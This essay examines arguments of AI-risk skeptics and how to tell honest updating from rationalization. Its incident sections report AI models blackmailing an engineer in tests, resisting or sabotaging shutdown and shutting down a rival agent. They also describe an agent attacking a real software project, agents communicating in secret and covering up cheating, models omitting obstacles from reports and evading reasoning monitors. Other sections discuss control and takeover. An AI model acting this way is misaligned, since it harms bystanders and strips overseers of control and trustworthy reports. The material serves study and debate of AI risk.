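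The result warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a skeptic quoted in Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and human researchers still direct the work. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's measured progress had only doubled. Part of the gap is because they had not had the model for long. But people also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster individual work does not translate directly into faster progress.

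If someone thought in late 2026 that human-level AI was 40 years away at the old pace, the wait would fall to 20 years, assuming that benchmarks measure progress toward it and that the pace stays doubled without rising further. On the same assumptions, Brooks's date of 2300 would move to about 2163. A doubling therefore doesn't refute a forecast of centuries, but such a forecast needs its own evidence, and Brooks has written that everyone who gives a date is guessing.

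The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more careful case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that making language models larger won't be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are still missing. He dismisses the idea that AI will find those innovations itself as a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He may be right that language models are not enough, but that doesn't tell us when superintelligence might arrive, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how long each will take to find. METR's findings are also evidence that AI has begun to speed up the search, though it does not yet search without people.

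Skeptics can point to real weaknesses. Current models still make more mistakes about pictures than about text, and their scientific judgment is unreliable. When Anthropic tested whether its model Mythos 5.2 could help teams of specialists with difficult research, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a small variation was. OpenAI's newest models are more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Robots remain clumsy, and nobody sells one that can do the housework in an ordinary home.

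These faults delay the replacement of human workers more than they reduce the danger. A company can't leave a power station to a system that fails one time in twenty, but an attacker who sends out a thousand copies of a program may need only one to succeed. A system with poor judgment may also be harder to control.

| Version of the premise | Standing in late 2026 | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
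| Language models cannot program or do serious mathematics | Refuted | Nothing |
| Larger language models alone will not reach human level | Open | A delay of unknown length |
| Robots will not soon match human hands | Right so far | Doubt about disasters in which machines must replace human workers |
| Human-level AI is centuries away | Possible, with little evidence for it | A very low estimate for this century, if true |
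| AI will not overpower humanity in the next year or two | Reasonable, though some well-informed people disagree | A low estimate for that period only |

According to Mother Jones, even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### No-drive

Many opponents of the no-drive premise accept its starting point, that intelligence serves goals but does not supply them. A brilliant chess player, for example, may care about nothing except chess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, quotes Mitchell telling the Spanish newspaper El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But if intelligence and goals are separate, superintelligence alone would not give a system those values.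 She may expect people to build them in or machines to learn them from human writing, but then she is relying on the builders' skill rather than on intelligence itself.

The main objection does not assume any wish to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which begins with a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself and acquire resources, because each would help it play more chess. He called such tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless counteracted. Swoboda and colleagues list four such goals that writers on instrumental convergence expect: staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, and keeping one's present goals.

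#### The coffee robot

In 2019 several well-known AI researchers argued about this on Facebook after LeCun and Zador published their essay in Scientific American. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot would press the button, without hatred or a survival instinct, because doing so makes it more likely to deliver the coffee.

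Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. So it presses the button even if *p* is one in a million.

Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, since they may retaliate or may have built other robots to protect themselves. Let *r* be the chance that a robot that attacks is defeated before it delivers the coffee. Attacking now gives it a 1 − *r* chance of delivering the coffee, so it attacks only if *r* is smaller than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If *p* is 1% and *r* is 20%, it leaves the person alone.

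Russell was right about his model, and Zador was right that the real world is different. But *r* depends on how strong the machine is. Retaliation would deter a weak robot but might not deter one that could hide, copy itself or win. Zador answered that a very powerful machine would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. Such a machine could end human control without killing anyone.

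LeCun gave five replies of his own, and most of them belong to other premises.

| LeCun's reply | Premise it relies on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to survive | No-drive | Many useful jobs, such as running a business, have no end |
| Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards | Control | Designers may not foresee every harm, and competition rewards speed |
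| Designers will be able to add new safeguards when something goes wrong | Control | A machine that pursues its present goal has reason to prevent the change |
| Every machine obeys physics and is open to physical attack | Resilience | A program can run in many places at once |
| A machine built only to stop a rogue one would win, given similar computing power | Control | Someone has to build it in time and keep it trustworthy |

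LeCun made one more argument for the no-drive premise. He said that goals a creature adopts as a means to other goals are much weaker than goals built into it, and asked why, if the adopted goals are strong, solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. But an orangutan that lives alone and eats fruit would gain little from ruling other orangutans, so its behavior is poor evidence about a machine that could do its job better with more computers and money.

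Russell's best evidence came from LeCun's employer, Facebook. LeCun cited its decision several years earlier to stop maximizing clicks as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only an extremely stupid designer would do. Both men had a point, because the company did correct the objective, but only after running the system at full scale. The system also had no means of resisting the correction.

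Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. By then the two sides were arguing over how well engineers would choose and correct a machine's goals. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later criticized the whole discussion as confused and shifted attention to probability. Russell had shown that seeking power can be the best policy for a machine, but not how often it would be, or how often ordinary training would produce a machine that follows such a policy.

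#### Experiments and incidents

In 2019 nobody had a machine to test these arguments on. Since 2025 researchers have reported many cases of models that protected themselves, misled people or exceeded their instructions.

In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional emails revealing that the model would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* lists tests in which xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than 90% of the time and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. In another experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for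 resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026).

Some models have also acted against real people. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 on a simulated network, the model tried and failed to attack a real software project, inventing people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often continued even after the testers told it that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test. In its reasoning, it frequently treated real targets as simulated.

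The break-in at Hugging Face that month involved many agents working together, which communicated in secret, violated their instructions, entered outside databases and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control, Christiano (2026) writes in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that the agents investigated their own mortality and that some sacrificed themselves. Self-sacrifice fits Russell's argument better than it fits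 a built-in survival instinct, since a machine that values survival only as a means will give it up when something else serves the goal.

#### Prompting, training data and carelessness

Defenders of the no-drive premise explain this behavior in three main ways, one of which is prompting. Researchers who want to find a model's limits build scenarios in which bad behavior is the obvious way to succeed, so some of the results are a response to the scenario. Anthropic said that better prompts could correct the limited misbehavior of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is reassuring. But it also said the misbehavior came from trying to complete the model's objective by any means possible, which is almost a definition of instrumental convergence.

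Another explanation for the blackmail is the training data. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that resist being shut down, and a model that finds incriminating emails just before its replacement may be continuing a familiar plot. If so, the blackmail is weak evidence of what a model would work out for itself, and it may also be easier to train away. But an agent with access to real systems can still do real harm by imitating a story.

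The third explanation, human carelessness, has become the most popular since the summer. Mitchell wrote of the Hugging Face incident that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions", and the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes her in support of this view. Newport compares OpenAI's experiment to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other incidents. In all four, an outside partner had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no connection. Anthropic wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather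 than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from the letter.

Carelessness explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic later replayed the test from shortly before the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13% under similar conditions, so the difference must come largely from the models. The result also partly supports the skeptics, because it means training can produce a capable model that rarely behaves this way.

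So one version of the premise still holds. No experiment has found a machine that wants to dominate people for its own satisfaction, and Pinker and LeCun were right that intelligence does not require such a desire. But a low estimate also depends on the claim that AI will not seek power for other reasons either, and that claim has become harder to defend. In at least some tests, models already deceive people, resist shutdown and take access they were not given when doing so helps them finish a task.

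### Control

If a machine's behavior depends on how people train and supervise it, the argument rests mainly on the control premise. Some evidence supports that premise. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, despite his high estimate of the risk of extinction, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", meaning that their aims fit what people want. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says he would probably trust the values of one Claude model, after ideal reflection, over those of an average person, but he worries about future systems.

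Companies can also inspect their machines far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect an employee. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no case as bad as the four it already knew of. This is a modest version of LeCun's idea that machines can police other machines. The company also says the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have flagged the attack on the software project. But Anthropic's first search had missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January and came to light only in August. A delay that long would be too late to stop a catastrophe.

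#### METR's review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides its case for safety into several claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad aims that nobody has noticed. If they did have such aims, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It also warns that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

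Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

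AI's harmless record so far does not support low catastrophe estimates from anyone who has given up the timeline premise and now relies on control. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a harmless record whatever the chance that human-level AI would act against human control (B) or that people would then fail to stop it (C), so the record gives no reason to lower B or C. A zoo that has kept only lion cubs has learned little about whether its fences will hold adult lions. AI is safe now mostly because its abilities are limited. Relying on that safety means relying on the timeline premise in another form, and the safety will disappear as abilities grow.

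That may not take long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Methods of control may improve along with the machines, as a skeptic could argue, but nobody can yet measure how well they are keeping up. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a good score on a safety test may only mean that the model learned in training to pass such tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that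 read its reasoning. Christiano reports that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of this shows that control will fail, but it leaves little reason to be nearly certain that it will succeed.

#### Checkpoints and human failings

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument they call "checkpoints for intervention". Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to turn it off. People could stop the process at any of these steps. Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from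 misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence could earn money, persuade people, break into systems and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument defines the machine as having many abilities, but a skeptic who says that people would simply unplug it also assumes that it has not prepared for that. Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, provided that people can recognize a dangerous system before finishing it and that every developer agrees to stop. Neither condition is certain, since developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023.

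Events since then have improved the record a little. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that METR was measuring a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress at the time. People have noticed that they reached a checkpoint, but they have not yet shown that they can stop there.

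The reply about carelessness is that people caused the incidents of 2026 and so could have prevented them. The Los Angeles Times column concludes that the human handlers are the ones to watch. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar "argument from human frailty" and warn that it can lose its content. Because people build the machines, one can trace any AI disaster to some human mistake, whether the result is a leaked password or human extinction. Blaming people also gives no reason to lower the estimate unless people are about to become more careful.

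### Resilience

The last premise is that humanity would survive even a hostile and capable AI. Its most careful defense comes from RAND, an American research organization that has studied nuclear war for decades. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and his colleagues asked whether AI could kill everyone by starting a nuclear war, releasing pathogens or deliberately altering the climate. Vermeer summarized the study for the public in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

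The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction through nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, but concluded that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints. They judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone and considered pandemics the larger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. The Sociable reports that they also thought AI could cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

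Extinction is hard to cause because even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. But that disease would still be the worst disaster in history, so RAND's findings on extinction do not support a low estimate for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such dangers, made a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that the order of events matters because an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry. Such an AI could set part of the population against the rest, as governments have done in past genocides, using simple weapons over any length of time. Remote islands would protect people much less from an AI that could send ships for centuries than from a sudden plague.

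That objection assumes that an AI can take control, which the Observatory would need to argue separately. But if the objection is right, counting the survivors of a single blow is the wrong way to test long-term resilience. A skeptic would have to show that an AI could not gain lasting power over people, and bunkers and batteries do little to show that. Christiano expects an AI attempting a takeover to have advantages in hacking, persuasion and politics, as well as in robots and weapons.

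#### The demand for a mechanism

Marcus asks his opponents to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal make a similar demand, based on long experience with environmental predictions. When they examine the supposed path to a catastrophe, they usually find that the new danger resembles older ones and has more ordinary remedies. Vermeer goes further and calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

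The usual reply is that people can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without foreseeing how. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing, but he can't name the moves that will beat him. If he could, he would be nearly as good as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, failing to imagine how a superintelligence would win is weak evidence that it would lose.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unexplained mechanism as proof of safety. But it takes for granted that both sides start with equal forces, as they do in chess. A grandmaster left with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well he plays. Skill helps only where the position leaves a way to win, so Marcus is entitled to ask how much power over the physical world an AI could get. His opponents can describe the kinds of power involved without predicting each step, and companies and armies are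 already giving AI systems more of that power.

Pinker pointed out that an AI would also currently need people to supply its chips and energy. In a 2023 article that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that a superintelligence would therefore want to preserve humanity, since it would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Because today's robots are too clumsy to replace those workers, this is a strong reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone soon, since it would be destroying its own power supply. But this reason holds only until machines can do the work themselves, so in the longer run it depends on a forecast about robots. Needing people also wouldn't stop an AI from taking power before then and keeping them at work.

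## How to tell rationalization from updating in these cases

Someone who reasons honestly from unusual starting beliefs and someone who reasons toward a conclusion they want can respond to the same news in exactly the same way. So an observer who knows only what a skeptic wrote before and after GPT-4 can't tell which kind of reasoning led to the change.

Political scientists face the same problem when they study climate opinion. American Democrats and Republicans often draw different conclusions from the same report of scientific agreement on global warming. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) reviewed the research in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* and concluded that two explanations fit it equally well. Republicans may reject findings they dislike, which is the usual explanation, or both groups may want accurate beliefs but disagree about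 which evidence is credible. A reader who already distrusts climate scientists has a reason to discount their report, whatever that reader hopes is true.

Many experiments designed to detect motivated reasoning have a related flaw. In one common design, researchers give all participants the same description of a study's methods but tell some that it reached a welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one. In another, they attribute the same information either to the participant's own party or to its opponents. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that besides changing what people want to believe, both designs often change other things that affect reasoning. For example, an unwelcome result is usually also surprising, and it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully.

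### How honest people can move apart

Two honest people can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

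Jern and colleagues' account of an older experiment is closer to the dispute about AI. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that ended safely. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe plant, so a contained one confirmed their view, while the opponents may have thought a safe plant would not break down at all.

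People could disagree about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face for the same reason. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that people can control advanced AI, and thinks a limited incident like this one had a 60% chance of happening by now if people can control it and a 40% chance if they can't, because uncontrollable systems would probably have done something worse. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should now be 93% sure. A worried observer starts at 50% but thinks such an incident had only a 20% chance if people can control AI and a 60% chance if they can't. That observer should now be 25% sure. Both calculations are correct, though a critic who saw only the skeptic growing calmer after bad news might well call it rationalization.

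Jern and colleagues also randomly generated situations in which some background factor affects what the evidence means. Honest reasoners' beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of them, so this is uncommon but not extremely rare. The researchers say the results of the earlier experiments can't rule out that participants reasoned this way, but they don't claim that participants did.

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Little proved a more general result. Under one natural model of how wishes influence belief, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an honest reasoner with different starting beliefs who would hold the same opinions after any evidence. Little concludes that comparing how people respond to information therefore can't reveal motivated reasoning. A skeptic's defenders can also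 construct starting probabilities that would make the skeptic's unchanged estimate rational, but doing so is not meaningful evidence that the skeptic reasoned without a motive.

### An experiment that separates the two

The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem by giving people a message that an honest reasoner could learn nothing from. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and racial discrimination, each with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that their number was too high or that it was too low. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one.

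Suppose a participant gives an answer that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and is then told that the true answer is higher. By her own account, a truthful source and a lying source were each as likely to say "higher" as "lower", so she should trust either message equally. But Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found that people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their political party. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and he found it again with new participants a year later. Different starting beliefs can't easily explain it, because each message was tailored to what the participant already believed.

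Nobody can run this experiment on Pinker's or LeCun's past writing. It needs a record of what each person expected just before the news arrived, and news that is uninformative by design. GPT-4 was highly informative, and nobody had recorded the skeptics' exact expectations. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, the political scientist Vittorio Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree a successful test must also vary what people want to believe while keeping everything else the same. That is impossible with Pinker, because there is no otherwise identical person who saw the same language models without having published a view on them.

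Thaler's messages were also unlike what people read in ordinary life. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari 2025) instead used real information about American ballot proposals and varied its order. Order should make no difference to an honest reasoner who ends up with the same facts. Learning which party supported a proposal had no more effect when people learned it before the other information than when they learned it afterwards. But order did matter when people were told to argue for or against a proposal. If they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. If they learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%.

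Public intellectuals and people who warn of catastrophe both spend much of their time arguing for positions they have already announced. Little and Nunnari suspect that such people are more prone to this bias than ordinary voters, though they tested only members of the public online. Cleverness may not be the problem, since *Bayesian or biased?* found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the beliefs unbiased reasoning would have produced.

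### Signs in the public record

An observer can check whether a skeptic's reasons and estimate changed as the evidence required, even without knowing the skeptic's motive. A sign of updating is useful if people who follow the evidence show it more often than people who protect a conclusion. Observers can look for seven such signs, though none is conclusive.

**The reason came before the surprise.** A reason published before an event can't have been invented in response to it. This sign is weaker for prolific writers, who may have published so many reasons that one was bound to survive. It counts for more if the writer emphasized the surviving reason from the start.

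Someone can reasonably keep a low estimate after losing a reason for it if that reason was not decisive. If they wrote that there was nothing to fear because human-level AI was far away, keeping the estimate after deciding that such AI is closer contradicts their original argument. Keeping it is easier to defend if distance was only one of several reasons they gave. An observer should rely on what they wrote at the time, since the experts Tetlock studied often misremembered their own forecasts.

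**The surviving reason stands without the lost one.** Replacing a failed premise can be legitimate, as Imre Lakatos showed with a theorem about solids. Mathematicians tried to prove that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for every solid with flat faces, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). Sometimes a counterexample refuted a step in the proof but not the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the remedy was to find a new premise that escaped the counterexample and supported the conclusion as well as the old one had. Likewise, a skeptic who loses the premise that timelines are long needs a replacement that supports a low estimate equally well and doesn't itself depend on long timelines.

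**The person admitted the error.** An admission shows that the evidence changed at least one belief. But it is weak evidence of updating if everyone can already see the error and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. An admission that weakens one of the person's remaining arguments is much stronger evidence, because someone who cared only about the conclusion would have reason to leave it out.

One sign of updating is that the estimate moved at least a little. If human-level AI becomes more likely within the horizon and nothing else changes, the catastrophe estimate has to rise. A skeptic can say that the same events also made AI look easier to control, but that belief is also subject to Carlsmith's rule that a present probability must equal the average of the possible later ones. Suppose a skeptic in 2019 thought fast and slow progress equally likely and put the chance that human-level AI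 would act against human control at 10%. If fast progress would lower that chance to 5%, slow progress would have to raise it to 15%. Few skeptics would have accepted that slow progress should make them more worried about control, and Pinker argued the opposite in 2015. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that the rule is too strict, but a skeptic who uses Bayesian arithmetic to defend an unchanged estimate can't ignore it.

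**The person says what would change the estimate.** This commits them before they know how events will turn out, as the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did. Failing to do so is only weak evidence of rationalization. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will name an observation that would refute it. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos replied that some of Newton's followers would have been as baffled by that request as some Marxists were.

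**The new position makes predictions that can fail.** Lakatos himself judged whole research programs by their predictions. A research program is a series of theories that share a core but differ in the lesser assumptions that protect it.

Lakatos called a research program progressive if it predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back as predicted after both men were dead. A degenerating program only explains facts that people already know. His example was Marxism, which predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. When neither happened, Marxists came up with explanations.

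A prediction also has to differ from what rival theories predict. Chatbots will probably go on making mistakes, but people who fear catastrophe expect that too, so those mistakes wouldn't support the skeptics. LeCun's forecast that companies relying on language models will keep failing to produce good home robots is more useful.

Even that prediction tests only how soon human-level AI will arrive. A progressive version of the no-drive premise would predict the behavior of capable machines. For example, it might predict that agents given longer tasks and more freedom will not become more likely to resist shutdown or take access they were not given. Supporters of instrumental convergence have so far done better by this standard. Omohundro's 2008 prediction that machines would resist being turned off has since come true in some tests, though prompting and training data may partly explain those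 results.

Lakatos thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating program and try to improve it, provided they kept its record public. Some programs recover after decades. A skeptic whose position predicts nothing new may therefore be sincere, but other people have less reason to adopt it.

### The five skeptics compared

In the table, the weakened reason is the expectation that progress toward human-level AI would be slow. "Unknown" often means that the person gave no number or that few of their early statements on the subject are available.

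| Sign | Pinker | Brooks | LeCun | Mitchell | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the main surviving reason before GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Had not treated the weakened reason as decisive | Partly | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Has surviving reasons that stand without it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Admitted an error | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
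| Moved the estimate | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Said what would change the estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |
| Makes predictions that can fail | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Adding up the entries would be misleading, because the signs overlap and some matter much more than others. The comparison also leaves out former skeptics who became alarmed, so it can't show how skeptics in general respond to surprise.

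Pinker's argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate was already prominent in 2015 and never relied on a date, so there is no sign that he adopted it to replace another argument. His argument for human control, however, relied on slow progress. He now calls for independent oversight, which gives weaker support for the conclusion because it describes what people should do, not what they will do. The way he has kept the control premise therefore looks more like rationalization than updating. It counts in his favor that he admitted AI companies were more reckless than he had expected, since this weakens a premise he still uses.

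Brooks is the only one marked "no" for treating the weakened reason as decisive, but this is weak evidence of rationalization, because he has never replaced that reason. His case depends on whether the reason is true. His dated predictions about robots pass Lakatos's test better than most, because many of his opponents expect capable robots much sooner. If he is right, capable robots will have been slow to arrive, but that is not evidence that they will be safe.

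LeCun's reason has hardly changed since 2019 either, and the most important sign in his case is that his estimate hasn't moved. If he did come to expect human-level AI sooner, as his opponents at the Munk Debate thought, his estimate should normally have risen at least slightly, but "zero concerns" leaves no room for any rise. The signs suggest that he is more certain than his reasons allow.

Marcus is the only one of the five who published a higher estimate, so he did not treat the old one as fixed. But he raised it because of Elon Musk's behavior, not because language models had improved, so the change shows little about how he responds when AI surprises him. His prediction that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 could turn out to be false, but it is a poor test of his position. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by then at 5% would also expect people to survive, and would have a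 95% chance of being right if that figure were correct.

Most of the entries for Mitchell are unknown because the evidence comes largely from two debates, and the only source for the first is a short summary that someone else wrote. If she had already applied the resilience argument to AI before 2020, little evidence would remain that she replaced her reasons.

The same signs apply to people who kept high estimates while their arguments changed. Some of them once feared mainly that a machine would follow badly worded orders too literally, and now fear that it will understand people perfectly well and deceive them. An observer can ask whether they wrote about deception before language models could interpret ordinary requests, and whether their estimates fell at least a little when the older fear became less plausible.
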